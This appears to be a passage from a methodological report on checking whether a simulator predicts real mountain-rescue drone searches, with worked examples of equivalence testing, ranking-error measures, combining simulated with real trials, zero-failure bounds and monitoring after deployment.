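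The service should draw its scenarios at random from records of past searches, because an instructor choosing them would probably pick the memorable ones. Crews should fly them in different orders, or practice will make the later scenarios look easier. Even a random sample may need to be large. Viola calculates that even if a simulator chose perfectly on every task in a study, the study would need at least 120 randomly drawn tasks to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the simulator's choices on new tasks would be within five percentage points of the best. The robot studies Viola examined in detail had at most 17 tasks. The calculation assumes the worst case, but it shows that a handful of scenarios can guarantee little.

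### Does the simulator give the right number of minutes?

Suppose the 12 crews take an average of two minutes longer on real searches than in the simulator, and the differences between each crew's two times have a standard deviation of eight minutes. The average difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.4), but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −3.1 to 7.1 minutes, and seven extra minutes could matter to someone with hypothermia. The result therefore does not show that the simulator has absolute validity, which is what the Vienna researchers concluded from non-significant differences in drivers' ratings.

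An equivalence test assumes that simulated and real results differ by too much unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing the data, the service decides how large a difference it could tolerate, say five minutes either way. Analysts then run two tests, one to rule out a true difference above five minutes and one to rule out a true difference below minus five. With a 5 per cent error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin.

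The table shows the results if the average difference and standard deviation stay the same as the study grows.

| Crews | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −3.1 to 7.1 | No | −2.1 to 6.1 | Not shown |
| 48 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No | 0.1 to 3.9 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes |

With 100 crews, the simulator's average differs significantly from the real one but is close enough to use. Twelve crews are too few to establish either result. These intervals cover only variation between crews, so they would need to be wider if the simulator had just a few scenarios.

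The choice of margin is the weakest part of the method, because a service that wants its simulator to pass can choose a generous one. The service should be able to justify the margin in terms of the decision, for example by asking doctors how much delay would change a patient's chances.

The simulator can be inaccurate for individual crews even when the averages are equivalent. With a standard deviation of eight minutes, the difference would fall between −14 and 18 minutes for about 95 per cent of crews. The service could safely quote the average to the police, but it would sometimes badly misjudge a particular crew from its simulator result.

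### Does it rank designs correctly?

Suppose the service is choosing among four control screens and has tested each one in real searches and in two simulators. The table shows the average search times in minutes.

| Screen | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 26 |
| B | 29 | 28 | 19 |
| C | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 36 |

Each simulator puts one pair in the wrong order, so Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the rankings, is 0.8 for both. But Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which are almost equally good, while Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which would lead the service to buy B instead of A and lose nine minutes per search.

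*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which takes into account the size of a simulator's ranking mistakes. For each design, analysts find every other design that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real performance among those pairs. They then average these differences over all the designs, and the best possible result is zero.

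For Simulator 1, B and C each have a largest violation of one minute, and A and D have none, so the MMRV is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 minutes. For Simulator 2 it is (9 + 9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4.5 minutes. Robotics researchers normally use success rates, but the calculation is the same.

Li and colleagues also explain why the ordinary correlation is not enough. It can be lower when the results don't lie on a straight line, even if the simulator ranks everything correctly. When all the designs perform about equally well, small chance differences can also change it greatly. Some rankings may still be wrong even when the correlation is high. When Kadian and colleagues tuned their navigation simulator, the correlation for a score that combined success with route length rose from 0.603 to 0.875, but five of the 36 pairs of programs were still in the wrong order.

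Viola calculated the most a decision could lose, given only the published statistic. If the simulator ranks a single design first, choosing that design can lose at most the MMRV multiplied by half the number of designs. For Simulator 2 that is 4.5 × 2 = 9 minutes, exactly what the service would lose. Correlations give much weaker guarantees. Among 51 published correlations from robot studies, none guaranteed choices within five percentage points of the best robot program for each task. Even a correlation of 0.995 was compatible with a loss of 14.4 points.

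Those are the largest possible losses, and real simulators usually do better. One automatic scoring system had a correlation of 0.992, which allowed a loss of up to 9.6 points, but choosing by its scores lost nothing. Still, a service that knows only the correlation can't tell whether its own simulator does better than the worst case.

Pooling different tasks can also inflate a correlation. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between simulated and real success across 16 combinations of four training methods and four robot tasks. Part of that may be because putting a mug on a plate is easier than fitting a ring onto a peg, both in simulation and in reality. Similarly, a drone simulator could show a high correlation because searches take longer in forest than on open moorland, but that wouldn't help anyone choose a screen.

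MMRV has a different weakness when researchers calculate it separately for each task, as this example with two screens shows:

| | Forest | Moorland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A, real | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Screen B, real | 40 | 34 | 37 |
| Screen A, simulated | 29 | 45 | 37 |
| Screen B, simulated | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The simulator correctly shows that A is faster in forest and B is faster on moorland, so its MMRV is zero. But the service has to buy one screen for everything, and the simulated averages would lead it to choose B, which is nine minutes slower overall. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables or, failing that, the MMRV with each design's real and simulated averages.

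Any measure of ranking is also uncertain when there are few designs to rank. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares two ways of scoring five robot programs in simulation, using 3,876 trials. The MMRVs were 0.064 and 0.056, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.10, so the study couldn't show which method was better.

### Adding simulated searches to real ones

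Real searches are scarce and simulated ones are comparatively cheap, so the service might want to combine them. Simply pooling the results would carry the simulator's errors into the estimate. A method called prediction-powered inference uses paired trials, in which the same search takes place both in reality and in the simulator, to correct for those errors:

Estimate = average of the extra simulated searches + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

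Suppose 400 extra simulated searches average 24 minutes. In 40 pairs, the real searches average 31 minutes and the simulated versions 26, a difference of five. The combined estimate is 24 + 5 = 29 minutes. That is lower than the real average of 31 because those 40 searches appear to have been harder than usual, averaging two minutes longer in simulation than the extra 400.

The method reduces uncertainty only if the simulator predicts individual searches well enough. If real and simulated times both have variance σ² and correlate at ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). That is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above one half. The extra simulated searches add some uncertainty of their own, which raises the threshold to 0.55 in this example. With a standard deviation of 20 minutes and independent searches, the results would be:

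| Data | Correlation in pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 real searches only | – | ±6.2 minutes |
| 40 pairs and 400 simulated searches | 0.3 | ±7.6 minutes |
| 40 pairs and 400 simulated searches | 0.6 | ±5.9 minutes |
| 40 pairs and 400 simulated searches | 0.8 | ±4.4 minutes |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding the simulations makes the estimate worse. Analysts can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight. With the ideal weight and enough simulations, any correlation improves the estimate, but analysts have to estimate that weight from the same few pairs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that with small samples, such a weighted method can produce intervals that miss the true average more often than they should.

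Badithela and colleagues tested the unweighted approach on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs at a time, plus hundreds or thousands of extra simulated trials. For one control program, real and simulated results correlated at 0.72, and the method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to produce an interval as narrow as real trials alone would give. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent.

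The saving disappeared when the researchers left out one of the second program's four starting positions, an especially difficult one. The correlation fell to about −0.05, although the robot, program and simulator were the same. Apparently, the simulator had mostly predicted that this position was harder than the others. The service should therefore calculate the correlation for the mix of searches it expects.

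Human crews make this harder because a crew that has found a walker behind a boulder will look there first next time. If a different crew flies the simulated version, the two results share only the scenario. Under the variances assumed earlier, scenarios account for 120 of the total variance of 400, so the correlation could be at most 0.3, which is too low for the unweighted method. If the same crew flies both versions, the limit rises to 0.6, assuming the remaining variation is luck. To reduce this carryover, the service could move the missing person to an equally difficult spot and have half the crews fly the simulated version first. Even in the best case, though, the interval would shrink only from ±6.2 to ±5.9 minutes.

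Badithela and colleagues increased their correlations by averaging simulated runs from 20 slightly different starting positions, which isn't practical with crews. Extra simulated searches also take up crews' time, and searches by the same crew are not independent. By the formula for effective sample size, 400 searches flown by the same 12 crews provide only about as much information as 37 independent searches.

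### When nothing goes wrong

The worst mistake a crew can make is to declare an area empty when the missing person is in it. Suppose this never happens in 60 real searches. If the true rate is *p* and the searches are independent, the chance of seeing no such mistakes is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95 per cent limit of 4.9 per cent for *p*, so the service could still be missing about one person in 20. A quick approximation to this limit is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of searches.

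The limit is higher if the mistakes cluster within crews. If the 60 searches provide only as much information as 16 independent ones, it rises to about 17 per cent. Getting the limit below 1 per cent would take 299 independent searches without a mistake, and getting it below 0.1 per cent would take almost 3,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change someone's mind. The paper is about tests for harmful output from AI models, but the same mathematics applies to crews. Suppose the service thinks that the rate of false all-clears is either 2 or 1 per cent. Sixty clean searches multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by (0.98/0.99)⁶⁰, or 0.54. The same record is weaker evidence when mistakes are rarer. If the possible rates are 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, it lowers the odds by only 6 per cent.

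Kaur's remedy is to use tests in which safe and unsafe systems behave very differently. The service could stage a search with a half-hidden dummy, poor light and a false lead. If unready crews miss the dummy 60 per cent of the time and ready crews 10 per cent, one success multiplies the odds that a crew is unready by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If the failure rates were 2 and 1 per cent, as in ordinary searches, it would take about 80 searches without a failure to lower the odds that far. However, the service would first have to measure the 60 and 10 per cent figures, and a staged search doesn't show how often such conditions occur on real mountains.

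### After the drones enter service

The study covers only one version of the drone, one group of crews and one season's searches, so the service should keep recording search times and comparing them with its forecasts after the drones enter normal use. The recording should be automatic, as it is when radar tracks pilots' responses to collision warnings, because crews may not notice or report their own mistakes.

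Suppose crews now fly 25 searches a month, and forecast errors for single searches have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The average error for a month has a standard error of four minutes. If the service investigates whenever that average exceeds eight minutes in either direction, it has about a 43 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A limit of 12 minutes cuts this to 3 per cent. If searches became eight minutes slower than forecast on average, the service would have only a 16 per cent chance of detecting the change in any given month with the stricter limit, but an 87 per cent chance over a year.

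The service should revalidate the simulator after any important change it knows about, without waiting for an alarm. Such changes include new drone software, a new camera or screen, a change in how it recruits or trains crews, and a move into different terrain. Even a change that looks small can matter. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error early in a robot's chain of processing can affect every later stage. For example, if a new camera makes the drone's software highlight more rocks as possible people, crews might start ignoring its suggestions.

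Validation can expire even without an obvious change. Viola tested whether an upper limit calculated for a translation-scoring tool's loss in one year still held the next year. Limits calculated from the MMRV held in only 39 of 55 cases. Limits calculated from correlations held in 53, but they were looser and so less informative. Translation scoring is very different from mountain rescue, but the result is a good reason to put an expiry date on a validation, just as accreditation limits a simulator to a stated purpose.

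Revalidation can be smaller than the original study. After introducing a new screen, for example, the service could have some of its crews fly a few dozen new searches, with forecasts again written down beforehand. If the forecasts are wrong, engineers can adjust the simulator to fit the new data, but they must then test it on searches they did not use for the adjustment. Miller also recommends keeping fitting and test data separate for the simpler formulas that analysts fit to a simulator's output.
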